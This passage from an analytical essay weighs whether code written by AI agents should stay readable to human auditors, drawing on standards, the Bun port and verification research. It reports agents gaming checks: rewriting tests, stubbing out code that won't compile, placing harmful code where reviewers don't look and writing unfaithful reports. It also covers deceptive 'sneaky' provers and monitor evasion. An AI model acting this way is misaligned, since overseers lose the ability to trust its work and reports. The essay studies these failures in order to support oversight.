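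An audit can also assign responsibility. Suppose the shop has underpaid 40,000 customers and a regulator asks who chose to round down. The auditor needs to know who requested the change, who approved it and what they knew at the time. Much of this is in the pull request and its history, but an approver who never understood the code can only confirm that they approved the change.

People may also have to take over when agents fail. Suppose a payment service starts sending every refund twice, and each fix the agents try makes the problem worse. An engineer then has to stop the refunds and repair the code by hand. Naur describes programmers with a comparable job, who diagnosed faults in an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. They had worked on the system full time for years, since its design, and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text. They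 couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Other teams, which had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers solved easily.

A company has little incentive to maintain its engineers' knowledge of its code. In an ordinary week, running an agent repeatedly until it succeeds may well be cheaper than paying an engineer to learn the code. When the agents can't fix something, the company discovers that it needs an engineer who understands the code.

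Finally, an audit can inform decisions about what to build next. The shop's manager might want to sell in Japan, where prices have no cents. The change could take a day or require a rewrite, depending on how many parts of the program assume that amounts come in hundredths. The manager doesn't need to read those parts, but someone needs to understand accurately how the whole program works. If only the agents do, people can choose only among the options the agents describe.

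### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a new section that requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to make its actions legible.

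日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new version with the one from August, reports that the principle on oversight belongs to the document's highest level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The principle forbids the model to hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. It also protects people's control over future models. An agent that wrote a handoff note explaining how later sessions could avoid a monitor would presumably break this rule, even if it never avoided one itself.

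The new version also has rules about memory. A model should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and shouldn't make unfounded claims about what it has stored or deleted. These rules concern memories of past conversations, but the distinction would also be useful in handoff notes. The manager asked for partial refunds, but the agent only guessed that the manager wanted them rounded down, and both an auditor and a successor agent would want to know that this was a guess.

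A duty to make actions legible is weaker than a duty to write legible code. An agent could truthfully report every file it changed and still leave code that nobody can follow. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and now defers to users' preferences, so a team that wants code suited to auditors will probably have to ask for it. OpenAI added a principle on oversight at the highest level, but it moved the principle on limiting and reporting side effects down to a level where users can waive it, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

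OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more, whereas OpenAI's document consists mostly of rules of action. Auditors can more easily check whether an agent broke a rule than whether it showed good character, but character would matter more in cases that no rule anticipated, such as the leftover cent.

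### What laws and standards require

Wang and Barr write that laws and regulations require people to audit deployed software and will do so for the foreseeable future. They don't name any, and some prominent rules require less than a human audit.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Under the requirements listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the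 tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Article 14 concerns how an AI system behaves in use and doesn't require anyone to read source code. An ordinary payment service also doesn't become a high-risk AI system just because an agent wrote it. If an agent wrote part of a program that scores loan applicants, the article would apply to the finished program and the people who oversee its decisions, but not to the review of the agent's code.

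The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to review custom software for vulnerabilities before they release it, but the review can be manual, automated or a mixture, according to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard. If a company chooses manual review, stricter conditions apply under requirement 6.2.3.1. The reviewer must not be the original author and must know review techniques and secure coding, and management must review and approve the changes before release.

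So a company that handles card payments can satisfy this requirement without a person reading the code. If it uses human reviewers, the author is less obvious when an agent writes the code. The engineer who asked for the refund change didn't type it, so on a literal reading of the standard they might count as an independent reviewer. GitHub's rule for Copilot, which stops the person who requested a change from giving a required approval, seems closer to the standard's purpose. Either kind of review checks for security vulnerabilities, and the missing cent could pass because it isn't one.

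Safety-critical industries are stricter about evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls for checking source code against its requirements, and for the most critical software, someone other than the developer must do the checking. But even then, a tool can replace a person's checks if the developer shows that the tool is dependable enough.

A law or standard can require oversight, a review or evidence of correctness without requiring a person to read the code. Companies that want people to read their code will mostly have to require it themselves.

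### When reading becomes a formality

The main objection to a duty to read is that nobody has time to fulfil it. If seven engineers each submitted 70 pull requests a week, a manager who had to approve them all would have 490 to read. Spending five minutes on each would fill the working week, and that isn't long enough to understand a sizeable change. The manager would approve code without reading it. This may be worse than having no rule, because customers and colleagues would believe that somebody had checked the code, and the manager would get the blame for faults they had no real chance of finding.

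More time wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Lermen says people stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results are correct, as researchers have long observed with other kinds of automation. He expects the effect to be stronger with AI research, which is hard to spot-check. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this automation bias, but awareness doesn't stop a tired person from trusting a system that was right the last hundred times.

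Defenders of human review accept much of this. They suggest that experts concentrate on the most important code, which in the shop would be any code that can send money out. That is a good defense against mistakes but a weaker one against deliberate harm, because an agent that knows which files people read closely can put harmful code elsewhere. The team would have to make sure that the code nobody reads can't move money.

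They also want companies to measure whether people understand the code, which a count of approvals doesn't show. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits along these lines. In a simple version, a company would ask the reviewer of the refund change what happens to the remainder when three items share $10.00. A reviewer who approved the change but can't answer hasn't understood it. Such questions take time, but a company could ask them about a random sample of changes. Reviewers wouldn't know which changes would come up, so they would have a reason to read all of them properly.

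The most demanding reply is to slow down, so that agents produce no more code than people can understand. Some safety researchers consider this an advantage, because it would limit how fast AI systems can help to build their successors. But Lopopolo's team would lose most of its tenfold time saving, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to faster competitors. Few companies would accept that for a desktop app. The case is much stronger for a payment service, or for experiments used to decide whether a model is safe to release, provided that people who take the time to read the code find its faults.

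## The case for giving auditors something other than the code

An auditor can sometimes decide whether to trust a program without reading its code. Agents can then write code in whatever form suits them, while people check something shorter or stricter instead: a specification, a record of tests, a proof, or a translation they can follow. Each of these saves reading but leaves the auditor relying on something they haven't checked.

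In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) predicts that people in every industry will stop reading most code line by line when they have other good reasons to trust it. He helps build a coding tool and says he isn't neutral. He thinks the speed of the change depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. He still wants a person to be responsible for each decision to ship.

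A specification is the simplest substitute. StrongDM, the company that bans human review, has published a coding agent called Attractor in a repository that contains no code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that the repository holds three documents describing the program in meticulous detail, and a note telling users to give them to their own coding agent. An auditor can learn from these documents what Attractor should do, but not whether a particular copy does it, since every user's agent will write a different program. Auditors therefore also need tests or a proof to check the code against the specification.

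### Testing from the outside

StrongDM's AI team started in July 2025 with three people. Its software helps manage users' permissions across connected services, so mistakes could give people access they shouldn't have. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's two rules, which forbid people to write or review code.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test, and an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is in the codebase. The team therefore switched to what it calls scenarios, which are stories of a user trying to get something done. It often stores them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that machine learning researchers keep back during training so that a model can't memorise the answers.

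A language model judges each run through a scenario. The team's overall measure, satisfaction, is the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

Thousands of runs an hour would exceed the limits of real services such as Slack, so the team had agents build imitations of six of them. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, understood that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, also required them to work with the popular libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. This is a sensible check because other people wrote those libraries, and the agents can't change them to fit the imitations.

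An auditor who accepts a satisfaction score has to trust the choice of scenarios, the model that judges them and the imitations. All three could fail in the refund example:

- A scenario in which a customer returns one item would pass. In a scenario where they return all three and get $9.99, the judging model might well decide that the customer would be satisfied, since few people complain about a cent. An exact check on the total would work better than judgement here.
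- If the imitation payment service rejects a repeated partial refund and the real one pays it, the scenario passes and the shop pays twice.
- A scheduled job that moves leftover cents to a private account wouldn't appear in any customer's story.

McCarthy reports no defect rate, so it is hard to say how well the method works. It is also expensive. He suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models has room for improvement. Willison finds the method far less interesting if it costs an extra $20,000 a month per engineer.

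Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Whoever wrote the scenarios could perhaps answer for a failure, but if they never thought about leftover cents, they didn't decide how the software should handle them.

Stannard's *Software 2.0* gives a more cautious example. He rarely reads the code of ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks down typed computer commands so that an AI assistant can tell which ones need a person's permission. He gives three reasons. The program has one narrow job and reports when a command is too complex for it. He can test it on thousands of sample commands with known results in under a minute. He also develops the assistant that uses it, so he finds and fixes faults quickly. He thinks most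 projects lack these advantages, especially those with user data and connections to outside systems, and he advises people to read most of the code that agents write.

### A million lines of Rust

The port of Bun shows what outside testing can do under very good conditions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and added about a million lines. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is unusually open about what went wrong.

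Sumner already had a test suite for the old version. It was written in TypeScript, which was neither version's language, and tested Bun from the outside, so it could also run on the new version. On one version of Linux it made 1,386,826 separate checks. Sumner merged the port only after the full suite had passed on all six platforms. No one had skipped or deleted a test, and he checked himself that the tests were actually running.

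Two other Claude sessions reviewed each change before the agents committed it. They saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching discrepancies, and he read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. He could do this because he had asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program, and Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig code understands the Rust.

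Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile (translate into machine code without errors). Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. An auditor who judged legibility by the amount of explanation would have rated that code highly.

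The port still introduced 19 known regressions, features that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Bun's Zig code, anything inside an assertion (a check that a condition holds) runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the version that users get. In one place this removed a step that kept web pages up to date while a developer edited them, so the feature worked in debugging versions but failed for some users. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved them.

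Another regression was easier to see in the code. Claude had left the number 64 where the original used a number up to 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. More than a million checks missed the mistake, but a careful reader might have caught it because a comment beside the number described it as a placeholder.

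Nineteen regressions are few for a change of this size. The team has fixed them all, though there may be others that nobody has noticed yet. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in the copy he examined in July.

The shop can't check its refund code this way because there is no older version to compare it with, and no one wrote tests for partial refunds before the agent did. Any new tests will be based on the manager's request, and the manager didn't mention the leftover cent.

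Rust gives auditors a check that the Zig version lacked, because Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error, except in blocks of code that the programmer has marked as unsafe. In July these blocks held about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines. An auditor looking for memory errors can start there and rely on the compiler for much of the rest, though only for errors that its rules cover.

### What a proof covers

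A formal proof extends this kind of guarantee to properties that people choose. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes a specification of what must be true of the result, and a program called a verifier confirms that the code satisfies it for every possible input. The auditor reads the specification and trusts the verifier. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* describes real bugs where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the later fix but the project's own tests can't. It also describes tasks where the code passes its tests but the prover can't determine within its budget whether the code meets the specification.

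The refund code shows how much depends on the statement. Let P be the price of the order in cents and r₁ to rₙ the refunds for its n items. An obvious safety rule is that the shop never refunds more than it charged:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P

The agent's code rounds down, so it refunds 3 × 333 = 999 cents on an order of 1,000. That satisfies the rule, and the same holds for every price and number of items. The proof succeeds and the cent is still missing. A stricter auditor could require equality:

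r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = P

The verifier now rejects the agent's code. But it would accept a program that refunds $10.00 for the first item and nothing for the other two. To prevent this, the auditor can add that every refund must be less than one cent away from an equal share:

|rᵢ − P/n| < 1, for every item i

With both conditions, the shop has to pay $3.34 once and $3.33 twice. The conditions don't specify which item gets the extra cent, which probably doesn't matter. The program could also send a refund twice or run a scheduled job that nobody asked for and still meet both conditions.

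An auditor can test a specification by giving it wrong answers and seeing whether it rejects them. The first rule accepts three refunds of $3.33, which should make the auditor suspicious. Researchers have used a similar test to train models to write stronger specifications, rewarding specifications that reject outputs the program can never produce. This works if the program is right, but the shop's function can never produce $3.34 for this order, so the training would reward a specification that ruled out the extra cent.

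Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a computer can check code against a specification, but no algorithm can guarantee that the specification matches what the user wanted, because the user expressed that in ordinary language. Agents also write specifications that don't match what they mean. Imandra's *Using Claude & CodeLogician to formally verify a Stripe Payment Flow* reports that Claude confidently wrote flawed proof goals, confusing what it meant with what it had formally stated. Imandra sells verification software, so the example is partly an advertisement. Imandra's tool also found a real bug in Claude's payment code and identified 84 cases to test, whereas Claude would have written about ten tests.

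Some partial remedies exist. *New open tool* introduces claimcheck, which has a language model translate the proved statements back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with that requirement. This could reveal that an agent proved something weaker than the manager asked for, but not the missing cent, because the manager didn't ask for anything about totals. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) evaluates a method that grades specifications against recordings of the running system. The method catches a specification that misdescribes the system, but if the system pays out $9.99, a specification that allows $9.99 will get a good grade.

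*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that a proof stops attackers from exploiting a gap between the code and its specification, so they have to look for a gap between the specification and the world. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes another problem, a "semantic gap", which occurs when the software behaves differently from the mathematical model that the proof covers. One reply there suggests writing the program in the prover's own language, which removes most of the gap. But much of the refund service consists of calls to a database and a payment company. These usually fall outside the proof, so it can show that the refund was calculated correctly without showing that the money arrived.

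Amazon's experience suggests that people still need readable code when they have a proof. Its engineers rebuilt the system that decides who may access customers' resources, proved it in Dafny and compiled it to Java. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* explains that they needed the Java to be readable, partly to debug it and partly to gain stakeholders' trust. Before deployment, they also compared results on 10¹⁵ production samples to confirm that the specification matched what the system really did. Few companies have enough traffic for a comparison that large, and a new feature can't be checked this way because it has no traffic yet.

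### Code that aircraft reviewers don't read

Aviation offers a precedent for leaving code unread. Engineers often design flight software as a model, a set of diagrams with an exact meaning, and a code generator turns the model into source code. The aircraft standard DO-178C lets reviewers check the model against the requirements and skip much of the review of the generated code if the generator is qualified for that purpose. To qualify it, the developer must specify what the tool has to do and show through testing and other evidence that it does so. The evidence must be stronger for tools whose mistakes could bring down an aircraft. According to AdaCore, which makes tools for this kind of software, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy the regulations.

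A language model would be hard to qualify. Osmani's reason is that it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. A developer could remove much of that randomness, but a repeatable tool can still be wrong every time. The input is probably a bigger obstacle. Testers can work out what a generator should produce from a diagram of a control system because the diagram has only one meaning, but an English request such as "Add partial refunds" could mean many things, and nobody can list the correct program for every such request. Qualification also applies to a particular version of a tool, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

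The alternative is to check each program and leave the generator unqualified. DO-178C also gives this some support. Moy and Ledinot's *Testing or Formal Verification* reports that the standard allows formal verification to replace part of testing, and that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation both found this cost-effective because it saved time on work they had to repeat during maintenance. This seems a better model for agent-written code. A proof checker is an ordinary program with a fixed job, and it gives the same result whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But someone still has to supply exact requirements, and shop managers don't do that routinely as aircraft makers do.

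### Provers and verifiers

Where there is no formal specification, the auditor might get an explanation that is easy to check. Asking a model for a clear explanation isn't enough, because a clear explanation can still be wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people could check them too.

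They used school arithmetic problems with known answers. A prover, written π, produces a solution π(x) to each problem x. A verifier v looks at the problem and the solution and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. In the ideal case, two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

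Soundness covers provers that try to deceive the verifier. Without it, a verifier that accepted everything would count as reliable whenever the prover was honest. Real models can't satisfy either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how close they came.

The training is a game with two sides. One model plays the prover and gets an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write an incorrect one that does the same. A round has two stages:

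1. The verifier studies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises both roles against that verifier. It earns the verifier's score when its solution fits its role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) and loses that amount when it doesn't. In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average score also got a fixed penalty, even if it was correct.

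In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, and a fresh prover then has to find new ways to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds, a stable outcome is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The proof doesn't cover real training, but the sneaky prover did need more training each round to deceive the new verifier.

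In the human tests, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first judged solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. As its training went on, the model began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors became slower and less accurate. When they judged solutions from the game's helpful prover, their accuracy rose over the rounds. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and many more of them were correct.

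The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. If the result holds, the training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, and a developer would have to keep that model out of real work.

The game's success depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth the game became unstable, and at an equal amount the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Nobody knows where a human auditor paired with a current coding agent would fall on this scale.

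The main drawback was that the model trained to be checkable got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. For a software company, a drop that large would mean explanations that people could check, but many more failed tasks.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

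Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the tax by keeping its reasoning separate from its proof that the answer is correct. Kim and Lee (2026) built a system along these lines in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One model, the solver, first learns to get as many answers right as possible, in any style. The solver then stays fixed, and another model, the translator, rewrites its solutions in a form that the verifier can check.

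This required a change to the definition of completeness. Kim and Lee ask only that the verifier accept a solution if it is correct, so a system can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. They add a condition called faithfulness, which requires the translator's final answer to match the solver's.

The translator also has a faithful role, in which it should keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly, and a sneaky role, in which it is given the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. Kim and Lee prove that the stable outcomes of the idealised game are exactly those where the translator is faithful and its output is checkable.

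On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model that Kim and Lee trained on the ordinary game got only 22.3% right, so separating solving from translating seems to have removed almost all of the loss in accuracy.

That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier used Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. Training ran for only a few rounds on school arithmetic. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no test with people, so it is unknown whether anyone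 could check them more accurately.

### From a number to a program

A translator would appeal to code auditors because the coding agent could write in whatever way makes it most effective, and people would still get something they could read. But translating a program faithfully requires much more than translating an arithmetic problem.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the translator only had to preserve one final answer, and a computer could compare the two answers at once. A program gives a different answer for each input. If P(i) is what the program does with input i, and D(i) is what the description says it will do, then a faithful description needs

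D(i) = P(i), for every input i

Suppose the description of the refund code says that it "splits the order total equally between the items". This is correct for three items totaling $9.99, but off by a cent if they total $10.00. With orders of up to $1,000 and 20 items, there are two million combinations of order total and number of items. A computer could try them all in seconds if the description were precise enough to compare with the code's results. But the whole service also depends on earlier refunds, repeated requests and the state of the database, and these create far too many cases to try.

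A translator that finds a new and valid argument for the solver's answer has done its job, because the argument shows that the answer is right however the solver reached it. But with code, the company still runs the original program, so a clear and valid account of a slightly different program would be dangerous, because the auditor would approve something that never runs.

The company could run the translation and discard the original, which is roughly what Amazon did with its readable Java. This works well if the readable version is fast enough and another tool can show that it behaves the same as the original. But the successor agent then inherits code written for people, so the company again has to choose which of the two readers the code should serve.

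Training would be harder too. The game depends on knowing which solutions are wrong, which is easy in school arithmetic. For code, the usual evidence is whether the tests pass. By that standard, the shop's refund function would have counted as correct, so the verifier would learn to accept convincing explanations of it.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

Auditors already rely on one kind of translation, the description that an agent attaches to its pull request. Agents were not trained through a game to make these descriptions faithful. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents made to public GitHub projects.

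The score had three parts: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. By this score, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, badly mismatched the change, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a test on 600 pull requests labelled by people, 74% of the descriptions it flagged were bad mismatches, but it found only 55% of all the bad mismatches, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

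Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 complete or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was unfinished or generic. A false claim wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can catch it by looking for the change. An omission is worse for an auditor, who can find it only by reading the parts of the diff that the description doesn't mention.

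Reviewers usually accepted pull requests with bad mismatches when they came from agents other than Copilot. Gong and colleagues' figures imply that reviewers accepted 107 of these 172, or 62%, compared with about 82% of the same agents' better-described changes. With Copilot included, the gap is wider, at 28.3% against 80.0%, but this may not show that reviewers notice mismatches. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 pull requests with bad mismatches, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

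Gong and colleagues recommend that coding tools check descriptions automatically before a reviewer sees them. A program can easily check whether an agent that claims to have added tests has changed a test file, but it can't easily check whether the description misses what matters. For example, "Adds partial refunds, with a test" is true, is the right length and names the right kind of file, but it could still leave out something the reviewer needs to know.

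Agents also make false claims outside pull requests, for instance about which commands they ran. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than honest reports, which are harder to measure. The study starts from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was false or unsupported. These examples are fairly clear, but they include only claims that a user doubted. A manager who reads that partial refunds now work, and then sees $3.33 on the screen, has no reason to challenge the claim.

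## Whether people and agents need different code

Many programmers think the same code suits both people and agents. If so, the dispute over which reader comes first would mostly disappear. The models behind coding agents learned from code that people wrote for one another, so conventional code should be familiar to them too. Clear code also gives either reader less to take in. On this view, a team that follows the usual advice about readable code serves its agents without extra work.

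The opposing view is that agents tolerate code that would wear people out, since they don't tire halfway through a 3,000-line file and can search a whole repository in a moment. In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, writes that some of the friction that mattered for people doesn't matter for agents. ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) describes a growing sentiment that models might as well write machine code if nobody has to look at it. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) had already proposed a grammar designed for models instead of people. If this view is right, a company's only reason to keep its code readable is that auditors need to read it.

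### The CodeHealth study

The largest test of the first view is *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026). It uses CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily people can understand a file. The score falls when a file contains warning signs such as deeply nested conditions or duplicated code. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that CodeHealth matched people's judgements of maintainability better than competing measures. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

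They collected 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines from programming competitions. Half scored at least 9, which CodeScene calls healthy, and the rest scored lower. They removed the comments and asked each model to refactor the programs, which means improving the design without changing what the code does. Every program had passed its tests beforehand, so a failure afterwards meant the model had broken something. The table gives the share of programs that still passed.

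| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Granite | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.5) | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The five medium-sized models all broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which were too expensive to run on more than 1,000 of the programs, showed no significant difference.

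Claude Code broke only about 5% of programs of either kind, partly because it attempted less, mostly renaming variables and tidying the layout. It improved the score of only 25% of the unhealthy programs without breaking them, compared with 69% for Sonnet on its own. The experimenters had switched off Claude Code's access to the command line, so it couldn't run anything to check its work.

The result for Sonnet has two possible explanations. The sample may have been too small to show a real difference. Sonnet did fail less often as the score rose, and it broke 13.2% of the healthy programs against 16.0% of the unhealthy ones, a 17% reduction that is within the 15% to 31% range for the medium-sized models. Alternatively, the link between code health and failures may weaken as models improve. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's advantage on healthy code runs from minus 1.6 to 7.1 percentage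 points, and even the top of that range is below 8.6, the smallest gap among the other five models.

Both explanations could be partly right. A stronger model may still make proportionally fewer mistakes in clean code, but if it makes few mistakes anywhere, cleaning the code won't prevent many.

The score was also a poor guide to individual programs. Borg and colleagues built simple predictors from the score, the program's length and the model's uncertainty about the text. Given one refactoring that failed and one that passed, these predictors would pick out the failure only 54% to 57% of the time. The models were about equally uncertain about healthy and unhealthy code, so code that is hard for people to follow isn't necessarily harder for models to predict. And competition programs are short, algorithmic and written in a hurry, unlike most code that companies maintain.

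### Clean and messy repositories

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran a more realistic test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality. They made six pairs of repositories whose two versions behaved the same but differed in cleanliness. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean repository by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy one. Claude Code then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in both the clean and messy versions, for 660 runs in total.

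The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. But on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. So agents seem to tolerate messy code, though they work somewhat less efficiently on it.

The saving depended on the task. When a change affected several modules, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the clean version of the code. When the work was concentrated in one very complex piece of code, it read 1.8% more, because the cleanup had spread the logic over many small functions. In one repository, the cleanup replaced two very long functions with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more.

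Pass rates above 90% leave little room for clean code to help. Agents do much worse on *LoLBench* (2026), where they build whole modules in large systems. The best agent completed only 32% of the Python tasks. Nobody seems to have compared agents on matched clean and messy code with tasks that hard, or with the strongest models of late 2026.

### Where their needs agree

People and agents both depend heavily on the names in code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression. In their own experiment, they changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did, using neutral placeholders such as `var0` in one version and names from an unrelated program in another. Language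 models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and their answers often shifted towards what the false names suggested. Neither different prompts nor extra training removed the effect.

Those models are old. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a result for GPT-4o, also an old model, whose accuracy at summarising code fell from 87.3% to 58.7% without meaningful names. Newer models may still have this weakness. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code.

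*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models directly. Fifty computer science students had tried to predict what short functions would return, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same functions to seven small models. Some versions had meaningless or misleading names. Others kept the original names but had tangled control flow, so the order in which the steps ran was hard to follow. The table shows the share of correct answers from the students and the two best models. It omits the other five because they did so badly on the original code that their accuracy could not fall much further.

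| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Tangled control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |

Tangled control flow lowered both models' and the students' scores by six or seven points. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 or 12 points but the students' by only two or three. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and traced the logic. But with only 50 students in total, this improvement could easily be chance.

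Types, which state what sort of value each variable can hold, probably help both readers too. According to research summarised in *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), they may help programmers by serving as documentation inside the code. They can also help the compiler catch an agent's mistake while the session is still running. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the share of commits that were repairs. With Claude Opus, it was 41.7% in TypeScript, which has types, and 48.4% in Python, which the study treats as untyped. With a model the company ran on its own hardware, the figures were 63.3% and 86.8%. Neither gap was statistically significant by itself.

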